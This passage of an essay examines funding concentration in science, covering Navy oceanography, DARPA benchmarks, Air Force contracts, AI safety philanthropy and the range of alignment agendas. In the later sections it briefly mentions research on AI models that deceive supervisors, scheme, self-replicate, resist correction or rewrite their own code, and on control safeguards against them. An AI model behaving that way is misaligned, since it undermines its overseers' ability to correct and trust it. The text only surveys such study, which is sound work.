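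Briscoe's evidence counts against steering, at least for people like him. It is weaker evidence against selection, because he acknowledges that the Navy narrowed its choices to broad areas such as physical oceanography and geophysics. Someone already working in those areas could feel completely free while a marine biologist had nowhere to apply. A second funder didn't necessarily help. Briscoe writes that in the 1950s the National Science Foundation, which had little money, decided not to fund anything ONR was already funding. This may have spread the money over more subjects, but it could also make it hard for scientists supported by one agency to turn to the other.

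Even generous grants could leave scientists dependent on the Navy for ships. In a 1959 letter that Oreskes quotes, the director of Woods Hole wrote that ONR supported physical oceanography without restricting specific research, but did not pay for enough time at sea. Research programmes therefore had to join military projects, which he said influenced their direction. Briscoe objects that the director was asking the National Science Foundation for money at the time and had a strong incentive to say this.

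Oreskes makes a persuasive case that some questions were neglected, because she names the ones that lacked support and explains why the Navy did not need the answers. She doesn't establish that the Navy narrowed oceanography overall. Before the war, American oceanography was small, poorly funded and mostly confined to shallow coastal waters. Without the Navy, marine biology might have made up a larger share of the research, but there might have been far less research overall.

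### Benchmarks and the rise of deep learning

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that American defence officials who funded AI research changed how the field judged its work and helped turn it into a field devoted to one method, deep learning. They base this argument on archives, 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018 at 14 leading AI conferences.

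The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was a dominant funder that asked very little of the researchers it supported. From the 1960s, it gave large grants to a few leading researchers, mainly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. One of its early directors of computing had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" Edward Feigenbaum, who received some of this money, recalled that a small group of researchers helped DARPA plan its programme. He also said that DARPA staff wrote the military justifications for Stanford's proposals, much as Briscoe says ONR did for oceanographers.

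Funding was concentrated, but the researchers disagreed widely. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated human problem-solving, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple parts. Most of them still assumed that a machine should reason by manipulating symbols. They had no agreed way to settle their differences. Their programs worked on small puzzles but rarely on larger problems. By the late 1980s, they had failed to keep many of their promises, and much of the money was gone.

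In 1985 the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears proposed a different approach, a competition in speech recognition. Every team would test its system on the same unseen recordings, and the team whose system transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. A fixed task like this, with a dataset and a score, is called a benchmark. All the teams had to share their methods. When DARPA held the first competition in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one that used hand-written rules. The following year, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won easily.

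Other parts of AI adopted benchmarks, and good scores gradually became necessary for publication at the main conferences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise says DARPA had the authority and money to make this the norm. However, DARPA didn't invent the idea. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces benchmarks to the late 1950s and says they became popular in the late 1980s.

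At first, benchmarks made AI research more varied. Linguists had dismissed the winning statistical method as "dumb engineering", and the competition gave it a fair test. Through the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods scored similarly but had different strengths. Some were easy to interpret, while others needed little data or came with mathematical guarantees. Reviewers still cared about these qualities, and computers were too slow for any one method to dominate the field.

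That changed in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but it was far larger and ran on graphics chips, which made training much faster. Researchers found that bigger networks and more data kept raising their scores. Koch and Peterson argue that the safest way to publish was then to make a small improvement to the current winner. A new method would probably score worse at first, even if it had more potential.

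Large networks also required money that universities didn't have. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Making networks larger gave companies fairly predictable gains, so they had little reason to pay for riskier alternatives. By this point, technology companies had replaced the government as the main outside influence on the field.

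Publication counts support the last part of this story. Koch and Peterson searched for keywords related to five approaches and found that publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while those on the other approaches stayed roughly flat. The alternatives therefore lost share without disappearing. This narrowing of methods did not necessarily extend to research questions, since Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of topics in AI papers rose strongly after 2012 before levelling off.

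DARPA's part in the narrowing is harder to establish. For most of the twenty-five years between its first competition and AlexNet, benchmarks existed alongside a healthy variety of methods. Graphics chips, large datasets and company money all came later. Deep learning might also have won under almost any system of evaluation because it worked so much better. No second AI field developed without benchmarks, so the counterfactual is as hard to assess here as in postwar physics. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and deep learning as influencing each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which favours deep learning, and deep learning systems are so hard to understand that researchers have few other ways to judge them.

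Koch and Peterson write that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, it let outsiders set its goals. A simple score settled arguments that decades of debate had not, and let newcomers see at once whether an idea worked. Deep learning went on to predict the shapes of proteins, and generative models brought AI closer to its founders' goal of general intelligence. In exchange, researchers gave up some interpretability, simplicity and efficiency. Koch and Peterson consider it unanswerable whether monoculture or free exploration is better at producing knowledge. But their history of AI is a strong counterexample to the idea that a field must explore widely to make progress.

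### The Air Force asks an open question

The strongest causal evidence comes from a more recent military programme. For years, the US Air Force offered small companies research contracts on narrowly specified topics, such as finding a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches while both were running.

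Howell and colleagues' main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the small-business research programme. In both kinds of competition, three evaluators independently scored each proposal's technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals above a cutoff that depended on its budget. The researchers could therefore use a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. They found no sign that anyone had manipulated scores to move particular firms above the cutoff.

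They then followed the firms until early 2023. The table shows how much winning a first award changed a firm's chance of each outcome, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Open award | Specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the small-business programme | +11.4 | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | No effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 | Negative, weakly significant |
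| Highly original patent | +7 | No effect |
| Repeat awards from the small-business programme | No effect | Positive, weakly significant |

The increase in military contracts is 69% of the average rate in the sample. Howell and colleagues treat these contracts as a sign that the military adopted a firm's technology, because the small-business programme gives technology no other route into regular use. The estimate is imprecise, though it was of similar size in many alternative versions of the analysis. Open awards had these effects even though they were worth only about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a specified award. Specified awards had no benefit before 2018 either, so their lack of benefit wasn't just a result of open competitions drawing away their best applicants.

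The effect of specified awards on repeat awards was large, roughly three times the average rate, but the evidence for it is weaker. The effect fits a long-standing complaint about firms that survive on one small research contract after another and never sell a product. Such firms are an extreme case of funder dependence. In 2019, about three-quarters of the winners in the Defense Department's small-business programme had also won in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy.

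### Openness or different applicants?

Applicants to open competitions were more likely than applicants to specified topics to have venture capital already (about 9.7% compared with 2.3%) and to be in places such as Silicon Valley. Comparing winners with losers doesn't rule out the possibility that either kind of award helps young technology firms more than established contractors.

Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age and size and for 25 classes of technology, which barely changed the results. When they looked separately at younger and older firms, the effects on military contracts and highly original patents appeared among the older firms. If open awards worked only because they reached start-ups, the effects should have been concentrated among the younger ones.

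The researchers also compared how open the specified topics were. They counted a topic as less specific if the wording of its proposals varied a lot. Winning an award in a less specific topic led to more and better patents than winning one in a tightly specified topic. The two groups of applicants were otherwise very similar. There was no clear difference in venture investment, which may depend more on the type of firm.

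The most convincing check used 507 firms that had applied to a specified topic and later to an open one. Among these firms, after adjustment for their characteristics, an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7 points. The effect on venture investment was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. Specified awards had almost no effect on firms that had applied to both kinds of topic. In a worst-case calculation, unmeasured differences between applicants could explain about half of the gap between open and specified awards in military contracts and venture investment.

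Howell and colleagues suggest that open competitions work because companies know about technologies that the Air Force hasn't thought to ask for. Winning also shows investors that a very large customer is interested. For example, the defence company Anduril won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

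This need not contradict the history of AI, in which progress came after DARPA stopped giving researchers a free hand. DARPA's speech competition specified the problem and the scoring but let competitors choose the method, so an unfashionable statistical approach could win. The Air Force's traditional topics often described the product it wanted, which left less room for surprise. A funder that wants variety therefore has to decide which parts of a project to leave open. Fixing the question may do little to narrow the range of methods, at least until one method performs much better than the others.

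The Air Force study is only indirect evidence about intellectual monoculture. It examined small companies doing applied work, many of which could sell the same technology to civilian customers. Academics studying basic questions usually have no such market, so an open call might affect them differently. Like any comparison at a cutoff, the study also does not measure how the call influenced the ideas that firms chose to submit.

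The outcomes were adoption, investment and invention, none of which measures the diversity of ideas. A highly original patent is one that cites earlier patents from many fields, so a thousand firms could all produce highly original patents on the same kind of drone. Proposals within an open competition were about three times as varied as those within a specified topic, by the study's measure of wording. But the Air Force ran many specified topics at a time and only one open competition. Fifty narrow topics on different technologies could produce a more diverse set of proposals than a single open call in which half the applicants propose drones. Testing this would require pooling all the proposals of each kind and comparing the diversity of the two collections.

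## How concentrated the funding of alignment research is

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) expects to give more money to AI safety in 2026 than all the other philanthropic funders on the main public list combined. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Funders rarely report alignment research separately, so the figures here are for AI safety as a whole, which also covers AI policy, protection against misuse, and training for newcomers.

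### Who pays

The list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. Manifund, itself a small funder, warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | AI grants paid for by Good Ventures |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate, including biosecurity and cybersecurity |
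| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | Money it plans to raise from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Grants from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Grants expected from its first round |
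| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | A figure Manifund obtained privately |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | A mixture of plans and estimates |

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Some of this money will take years to spend. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years, for example. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 counts something slightly different. It is the total of public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which supports work on catastrophic risks in general.

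AI companies also employ alignment researchers, but they don't appear to publish what those teams cost. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. The figures companies do publish are for outside research. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, and Mercor, which sells AI training data, has promised $5 million.

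Figures for government funding are incomplete too. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects. We can't work out the total for the US programme without the number of awards.

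### Fewer than two effective funders

The 2025 grants in Manifund's table add up to about $566 million, and Coefficient gave 72% of that. The squared shares of the eight funders that gave money sum to 0.54, of which Coefficient contributes 0.52. The effective number of funders is the inverse of that sum, 1.85, so the funding was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had each given half.

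Expected giving for 2026 is about $1.85 billion. Coefficient's share falls to 54% even though its giving more than doubles, because other funders' giving is growing faster. The sum of squared funding shares is 0.33, and the effective number of funders is 3.0. Manifund's grants database, Trace, lists more than 800 AI safety funders, so a raw count would make the field look far more varied.

These results depend on what one counts. The table below shows how much they change under different assumptions.

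| Version | Largest funder's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 72% | 1.85 |
| 2025, only Coefficient's main AI fund ($324 million) | 67% | 2.1 |
| 2025, if Coefficient really gave $500 million | 76% | 1.7 |
| 2026, as listed | 54% | 3.0 |
| 2026, with Moskovitz's and Jaan Tallinn's money grouped by donor | 56% | 2.9 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.4 |
| 2026, with published company and government sums | 51% | 3.3 |
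| 2026, with three company teams at $200 million each | 41% | 4.8 |

Double counting barely changes the effective number of funders. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 grants, alongside its founding donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and both are also funding Lightcone Commons. Assigning that money to the donors lowers the number only from 3.0 to 2.9. Some dollars also appear in the list twice because Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, but Manifund projects that BlueDot will give only $11 million.

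Grants missing from the data could matter more. Coefficient's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, and its records for 2025 are also incomplete. If Coefficient gave $500 million in 2025 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the effective number of funders would be 1.7.

The 2026 result also depends heavily on an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Excluding the foundation reduces the effective number to 2.4.

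A broad definition of AI safety can make funding look either more or less concentrated. Macroscopic's $100 million covers animal welfare and democracy as well as AI, and by one analyst's count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86% of SFF's money went to AI. Removing unrelated grants from the smaller funders' totals would make Coefficient look more dominant, while removing Coefficient's policy and training grants would make it look less dominant. Trace's data can't resolve this, because Manifund mostly uses AI to label the grants by cause and warns that the labels may be wrong.

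Adding the published company and government sums barely raises the effective number, even if NVIDIA's computing counts as $50 million a year and the whole Alignment Project pool as about $35 million of new money. Including in-house company teams could raise it much more. If three companies each spent $200 million a year on such teams, a hypothetical figure, the effective number would rise to 4.8. That figure would fairly describe who pays for alignment research in general, but the added money would not help a nonprofit looking for a grant, because the companies' teams spend nearly all of it on their own staff and computers.

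### Could another funder replace the largest one?

Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, proposes a better test of over-concentration than counting funders, which is to ask whether another funder could take over as a grantee's majority funder if its main funder left. He believes that many of Coefficient's grantees have no other funder that could do this.

The sums support his view for large organisations. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Replacing that would take at least $35 million a year, more than half of what SFF expects to give in total in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation and Longview could afford it more easily, but a new funder would also have to want the same research. Astralis, for example, has the money but concentrates on Europe and Asia.

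Funding can be concentrated even when there are several funders, if one gives nearly all the money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces new funding for a safety research nonprofit. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies grant records from other sites, lists a three-year, $28.7 million grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI, starting in September 2025. If the announced total includes that grant, Coefficient may have supplied about 95% of the money.

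People who need small grants have more options. Five funders in the bulletin reported how many grants they made in 2025, and Coefficient made 45% of those grants, well below its share of the money. A researcher who wants $30,000 can try BlueDot, Manifund or Lightcone Commons. But these options can disappear quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, but its public records show only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

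In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures make up a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy, and asks other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example of a blind spot, it says it was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that AISTOF had been funding some in the meantime. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient considers outstanding, such as those to certain conservative policy groups.

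Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. They can't all have managed this in 2025 with grants from the funders in the bulletin alone. Coefficient gave $409 million and the other funders gave a total of $157 million. If every grantee had taken at most half its grant income from Coefficient, Coefficient could have given no more than $157 million. Some grantees may have made up the difference with money from governments, companies or donors the bulletin doesn't list.

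Coefficient estimates that it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because a dollar from another donor can allow a grantee to accept another from Good Ventures. Coefficient is recruiting donors to advise, which may bias its estimate, but Muehlhauser (2026), writing from inside Coefficient, also described a shortage of outside money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he wrote that good organisations still had funding gaps partly because they wanted to diversify their funding and money from other sources was scarcer than Coefficient's.

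### One giant funder or several

Lewars asks donors to imagine a 2027 in which Coefficient is twice as big and one in which there are two Coefficients of its present size. He prefers the second. With the expected 2026 figures, one funder giving $2 billion would lower the effective number of funders to 2.0, while splitting the same total between two funders giving $1 billion each would raise it to 3.8.

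Lewars's main reason is that a single programme officer's decision can determine whether a grantee survives. Teams of grant-makers are also less likely to share a blind spot if they work in separate organisations. A dominant funder is a single point of failure. The charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was much smaller than Coefficient, but its collapse in 2022 still did great damage to the groups that relied on it. Lewars also doubts that one organisation can be good at both $100,000 grants to start projects and $100 million grants to expand them.

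*Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal from Manifund, gives an example of what a separate funding source can do. In 2023, four people with independent budgets gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group that later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient's record grant. Manifund chose this success to advertise its programme, so the example doesn't show how often such grants succeed.

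Several funders may duplicate effort by investigating the same applicant, or two may each give it a large grant without realising the other has. They can avoid this by talking, but that takes time. New foundations will also probably make worse decisions at first than an experienced one. Lewars accepts these drawbacks for the sake of a healthier field. He has a stake in the argument, since he sells advice to donors and runs his own fund, though in global health.

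The shortage of grant-makers is a more serious objection. Muehlhauser expected each new grant-maker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and wrote that when a strong candidate declined a job, Coefficient often left it unfilled rather than hiring someone slightly weaker. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has about 75 of the roughly 140 staff working on AI safety at the listed funders. New foundations might simply hire them away. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a new grants platform, also warns that the field lacks the people to spend the coming money well.

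But SFF and Lightcone Commons rely on part-time evaluators, who are easier to find. An SFF evaluator asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient couldn't do the same. He replied that much of his team's work was identifying missing organisations and recruiting founders, which takes far more time than judging applications. So part-timers may be able to review existing projects but not do much to create new ones.

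Lewars uses the shortage to support his position. He doubts that any large grant-maker can more than double its giving in a year, so if donors send everything to Coefficient, much of it may go unspent. Coefficient's AI work has already exceeded that limit, growing from $351 million to over $1 billion in a year, although the organisation as a whole has grown more slowly.

The most worrying objection is the unilateralist's curse. When many funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs to persuade only the most optimistic of them. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of backing a particular harmful project by mistake. With one funder the project has a 5% chance of getting money, but with five independent funders the chance is 23%:

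1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

By the same arithmetic, having more funders helps good projects that some funders misjudge. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, five funders will all reject it only 1% of the time. Which effect matters more depends on how much damage a bad project can do. A useless theory paper wastes only money, but a project that helps people build dangerous systems could do lasting harm.

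Lewars answers that a handful of large funders who share information are much less exposed to the curse than a hundred would be, and that a lone funder has no peers to talk it out of a mistake. But if the five funders agreed to follow a majority vote, they would lose much of the benefit of being five. The chance of the harmful project being funded would fall to about 0.1%, but the chance of the good one going unfunded would rise from 1% to 32%. A sensible compromise would be for funders to consult each other about potentially dangerous projects and decide separately about everything else.

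All these calculations assume that the funders judge independently, which they would not do if they relied on the same advisers.

### Money from OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation makes its decisions independently of Coefficient, so it could add a separate opinion. However, it is not independent of OpenAI, whose systems alignment researchers study. Its wealth depends on the company's success, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience team. So far the foundation has published more detail about its other giving. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million for health data, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes $50 million for community groups. The foundation has no public application process for AI safety work.

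Anthropic's potential is larger and less certain. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three pools of charitable money:

- The company's Public Benefit Fund holds shares worth about $74 billion. Anthropic has not announced when it will distribute them, and has mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses.
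- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by one estimate, and the company's matching contributions could add about $53 billion. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, but they can change their minds.

At the share price in late November, the employees' pledges and the matching money were together worth about $70 billion. We don't know how much of this money will go to AI safety, and much of it may go to global health or other causes. If 1% went to AI safety each year, it would add $700 million to the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. If donors gave that $700 million through Coefficient, the effective number of funders would drop from 3.0 to 2.2. If they gave it through a single new foundation, the number would rise to 4.0, and if it came from many small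 donors who decided separately, the number would rise to about 5.8.

Much of the money is likely to go through existing advisers. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) singles out Coefficient as well placed to direct it. Coefficient already advises dozens of other AI safety donors, and Muehlhauser wrote that some have billions to give. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all causes. Busy employees who suddenly become wealthy also have reason to use an adviser their colleagues trust.

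Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) warns of groupthink because many people at safety nonprofits already share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. Some ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, also names Longview and Astralis as likely channels for the employees' donations. But according to Manifund, Astralis refuses donations from employees of major AI companies so that it can fund groups that need to be independent of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also turns down money from AI companies and their executives.

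Other funders also have people in common. JueYan Zhang runs AISTOF and sits on the AI safety advisory board at Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders in the bulletin. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, and evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. These overlaps don't show that the funders reject the same ideas. Lightcone Commons, for example, has fifteen evaluators, some of whom disagree sharply about AI.

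A donor can also get independent judgment without setting up a foundation. Moskovitz gave $29 million through SFF, so its evaluators, rather than Coefficient's staff, recommended how to spend it. Anthropic's employees could do the same with their own money. Coefficient says it usually helps donors make their own grants instead of pooling their money, so the independence of employees who work with it would depend on how often they turn down its recommendations.

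## How wide the range of alignment agendas is

The fullest record of what alignment researchers work on is a series of annual lists published on the field's online forums. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* appeared in 2023, followed by *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. Arb Research produced the third list with money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Each entry describes an agenda, names some of the people pursuing it and links to recent work. The reviewers call the lists shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects, and they spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025.

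Excluding the sections on particular organisations, the lists contain about 49 agendas in 2023, 47 in 2024 and 74 in 2025. Much of the increase in 2025 comes from narrower categories rather than a wider range of research. The 2024 list had three entries on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can or will do. The 2025 list had twelve, including separate entries for tests of deception, scheming and self-replication. Those nine extra entries account for a third of the increase.

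The reviewers also searched more thoroughly. The lists contained roughly 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year, which would have raised the 2024 total to only about 360. The rest of the increase presumably came from the more thorough search. In 2025 the team collected every paper on arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with all the papers by about 120 safety researchers.

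### Agendas that disappear and return

An agenda can disappear from the lists without researchers abandoning its question. The 2023 list included a project at Anthropic to make language models reason in plain English and then check that reasoning for signs of deception. The 2024 review listed it among the agendas with no public output that year. In 2025, a very similar idea, now called chain-of-thought monitoring, had 17 outputs.

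Teams also break up while their work continues elsewhere. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which had planned to build an automated alignment researcher. A reader suggested that the 2024 list should treat the team itself as inactive, not just its name. One of the reviewers replied that other people were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed. The 2024 list put the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, in its "graveyard", but the 2025 list included agent foundations as an agenda with ten outputs.

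Some agendas merged. In 2023 two groups had separate plans for AI systems whose actions come with a mathematical proof of safety, and the reviewers wrote that they hoped the plans would merge. The 2024 list combines them in a single entry, guaranteed-safe AI. Other agendas were so small that they could end if one person changed jobs. A project on stopping AI systems from making self-fulfilling predictions had an estimated staff of one in 2023 and was not on the 2024 list.

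New headings don't always mean new research. Arb Research added a section in 2025 on problems that involve many AI systems or many people, but it includes Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, who were already on the 2023 and 2024 lists for their work on game theory and cooperation. Emergent misalignment is a better example of a new agenda. This discovery, that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, had no entry in 2024 and 17 outputs in 2025.

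### Staff estimates

The reviewers estimated how many full-time staff worked on many of the agendas. Most of the figures are guesses from public information.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | about 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 500 |
| Capability evaluations | about 63 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Control | 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | about 6 | 10–50 | 10–100 |
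| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |

Iterative alignment means adjusting a model's behaviour through further training, which AI companies do to nearly all their products. AI control is the design of safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them. The learning-theoretic agenda is a mathematical theory of agents, and brain-like AI safety studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts.

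These figures show very large differences in size between agendas, but they are too rough to show much about how those sizes have changed. The 2025 range for control is compatible with its staff having fallen by almost half or grown more than fivefold. There is also no sign that half the people in iterative alignment left. The reviewers described the later figure as the number working on it "in some sense".

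An earlier inventory, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, gives some team sizes for 2022, such as about ten people on a project to measure whether models are truthful. It is organised mainly by team, so its entries can't be matched one by one to the later agendas.

### The effective number of agendas

The 2025 list includes the number of outputs for each of its 74 agendas, 772 in total. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, has the most, with 57. Sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, is second with 44. Calculated from these counts, the Simpson effective number is 42 and the Shannon effective number is 56, so no single agenda dominates by this measure.

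Sorting the same outputs by the list's seven main headings lowers the Simpson effective number to 4.5. Three headings, on evaluations, the behaviour of current models and their internal workings, contain 79% of the outputs. The effective number depends on how broadly agendas are grouped, so neither value is the right one.

Staff estimates give a very different result. The 2024 list has estimates for 41 of its 47 agendas, many of them ranges such as 1–10. The table below shows the Simpson effective number with every agenda at the low end of its range and with every agenda at the high end, counting figures such as "100+" as 100.

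| | Low ends | High ends |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 agendas | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Without iterative alignment | 6.3 | 16.6 |

The answer therefore depends mostly on whether company teams that train commercial models count as alignment researchers. If they do, the field looks close to a monoculture when measured by staff. If they don't, it isn't clear whether the effective number of agendas is nearer 6 or 17. The 2023 list lacks staff figures for so many agendas that comparing the two years would mean little.

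The output counts are also rough, because a two-page post counts as much as a year-long experiment and the same work can appear under several agendas. The team used language models to help collect and sort the links, which caused some errors. In a comment on the 2025 review, someone from AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research, reported that the three outputs listed for its agenda had correct links but apparently invented titles, and that a listed critique didn't exist. These errors are a reason to treat the smaller counts with caution, although wrong titles alone don't change them.

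### Sorting texts by computer

Kirchner and colleagues tried a less subjective approach in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They converted research papers and forum posts into embeddings and used an algorithm to sort them into five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They also found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing at once.

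The five clusters are a rough map of the field at the time, not a count of its agendas, because algorithms of this kind usually need a person to choose the number of clusters or how fine they should be. The division between agents, which act in the world, and tools such as language models is also out of date. It made sense in 2022, but companies now build their most capable agents out of language models.

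The obvious next step would be to apply one clustering method to everything published since. Arb Research tried automated clustering for its 2025 list, but decided the results weren't very good and sorted the work by hand with some help from language models. The current picture of the field therefore depends on a small team's judgement about what belongs together, though the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

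### Where the field ends

Most of the people on the shallow reviews' lists worry about AI systems that become very capable and escape human control. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked instead at research published as safety work in journals and at conferences. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers about AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed citations from 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 candidates, and they kept the 383 that focused on AI, gave safety as a motivation and offered lessons beyond one application.

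They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes when its training data are mislabelled or its input is blurred. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes an agent that resists correction or rewrites its own code. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the priorities on alignment forums. A map of words that occurred together in the papers' titles and abstracts had four clusters, centred on society's concerns about AI, safe reinforcement learning (training by reward), classification, and attacks that trick a model with altered input.

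Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than the effort to prevent an existential catastrophe, and that it continues older traditions of safety engineering. The evidence supports this, at least if safety includes reliability. But the result depends partly on the search terms. A search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data whose authors may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The review also left out forum posts and most preprints, and its search ended in November 2023.

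The study doesn't show that alignment has a wide range of agendas. A hundred methods for making a classifier work on blurred photographs would add a lot of variety to AI safety, but they might not help with a system that deliberately misleads its supervisors. Whether to count them toward the range of alignment agendas depends on whether one expects reliability methods to help with deliberate deception.

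Other inventories define the field differently. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats alignment as the technical core of a wider safety effort and samples papers from four areas: training with human feedback, red-teaming and evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and robustness. These areas do not include agent foundations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes secure facilities for testing models and forecasts of AI's effects on society, neither of which the shallow reviews cover. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 areas of technical safety research that it wanted to fund, and Dickens reviewed 34 areas in a report commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities. These totals, like those of the shallow reviews, depend on how finely each author divided the subject.

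Adding AI ethics would widen the range further, though Roytburg and Miller found that ethics and safety researchers seldom write papers together.

Companies pose a different problem, because they don't publish everything. The 2025 list has separate sections for the large AI companies, with 54 outputs from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. That is only about 7% of its outputs, though these companies' training teams make up most of the estimated staff. Unpublished company work could make the field either broader or narrower than it looks.

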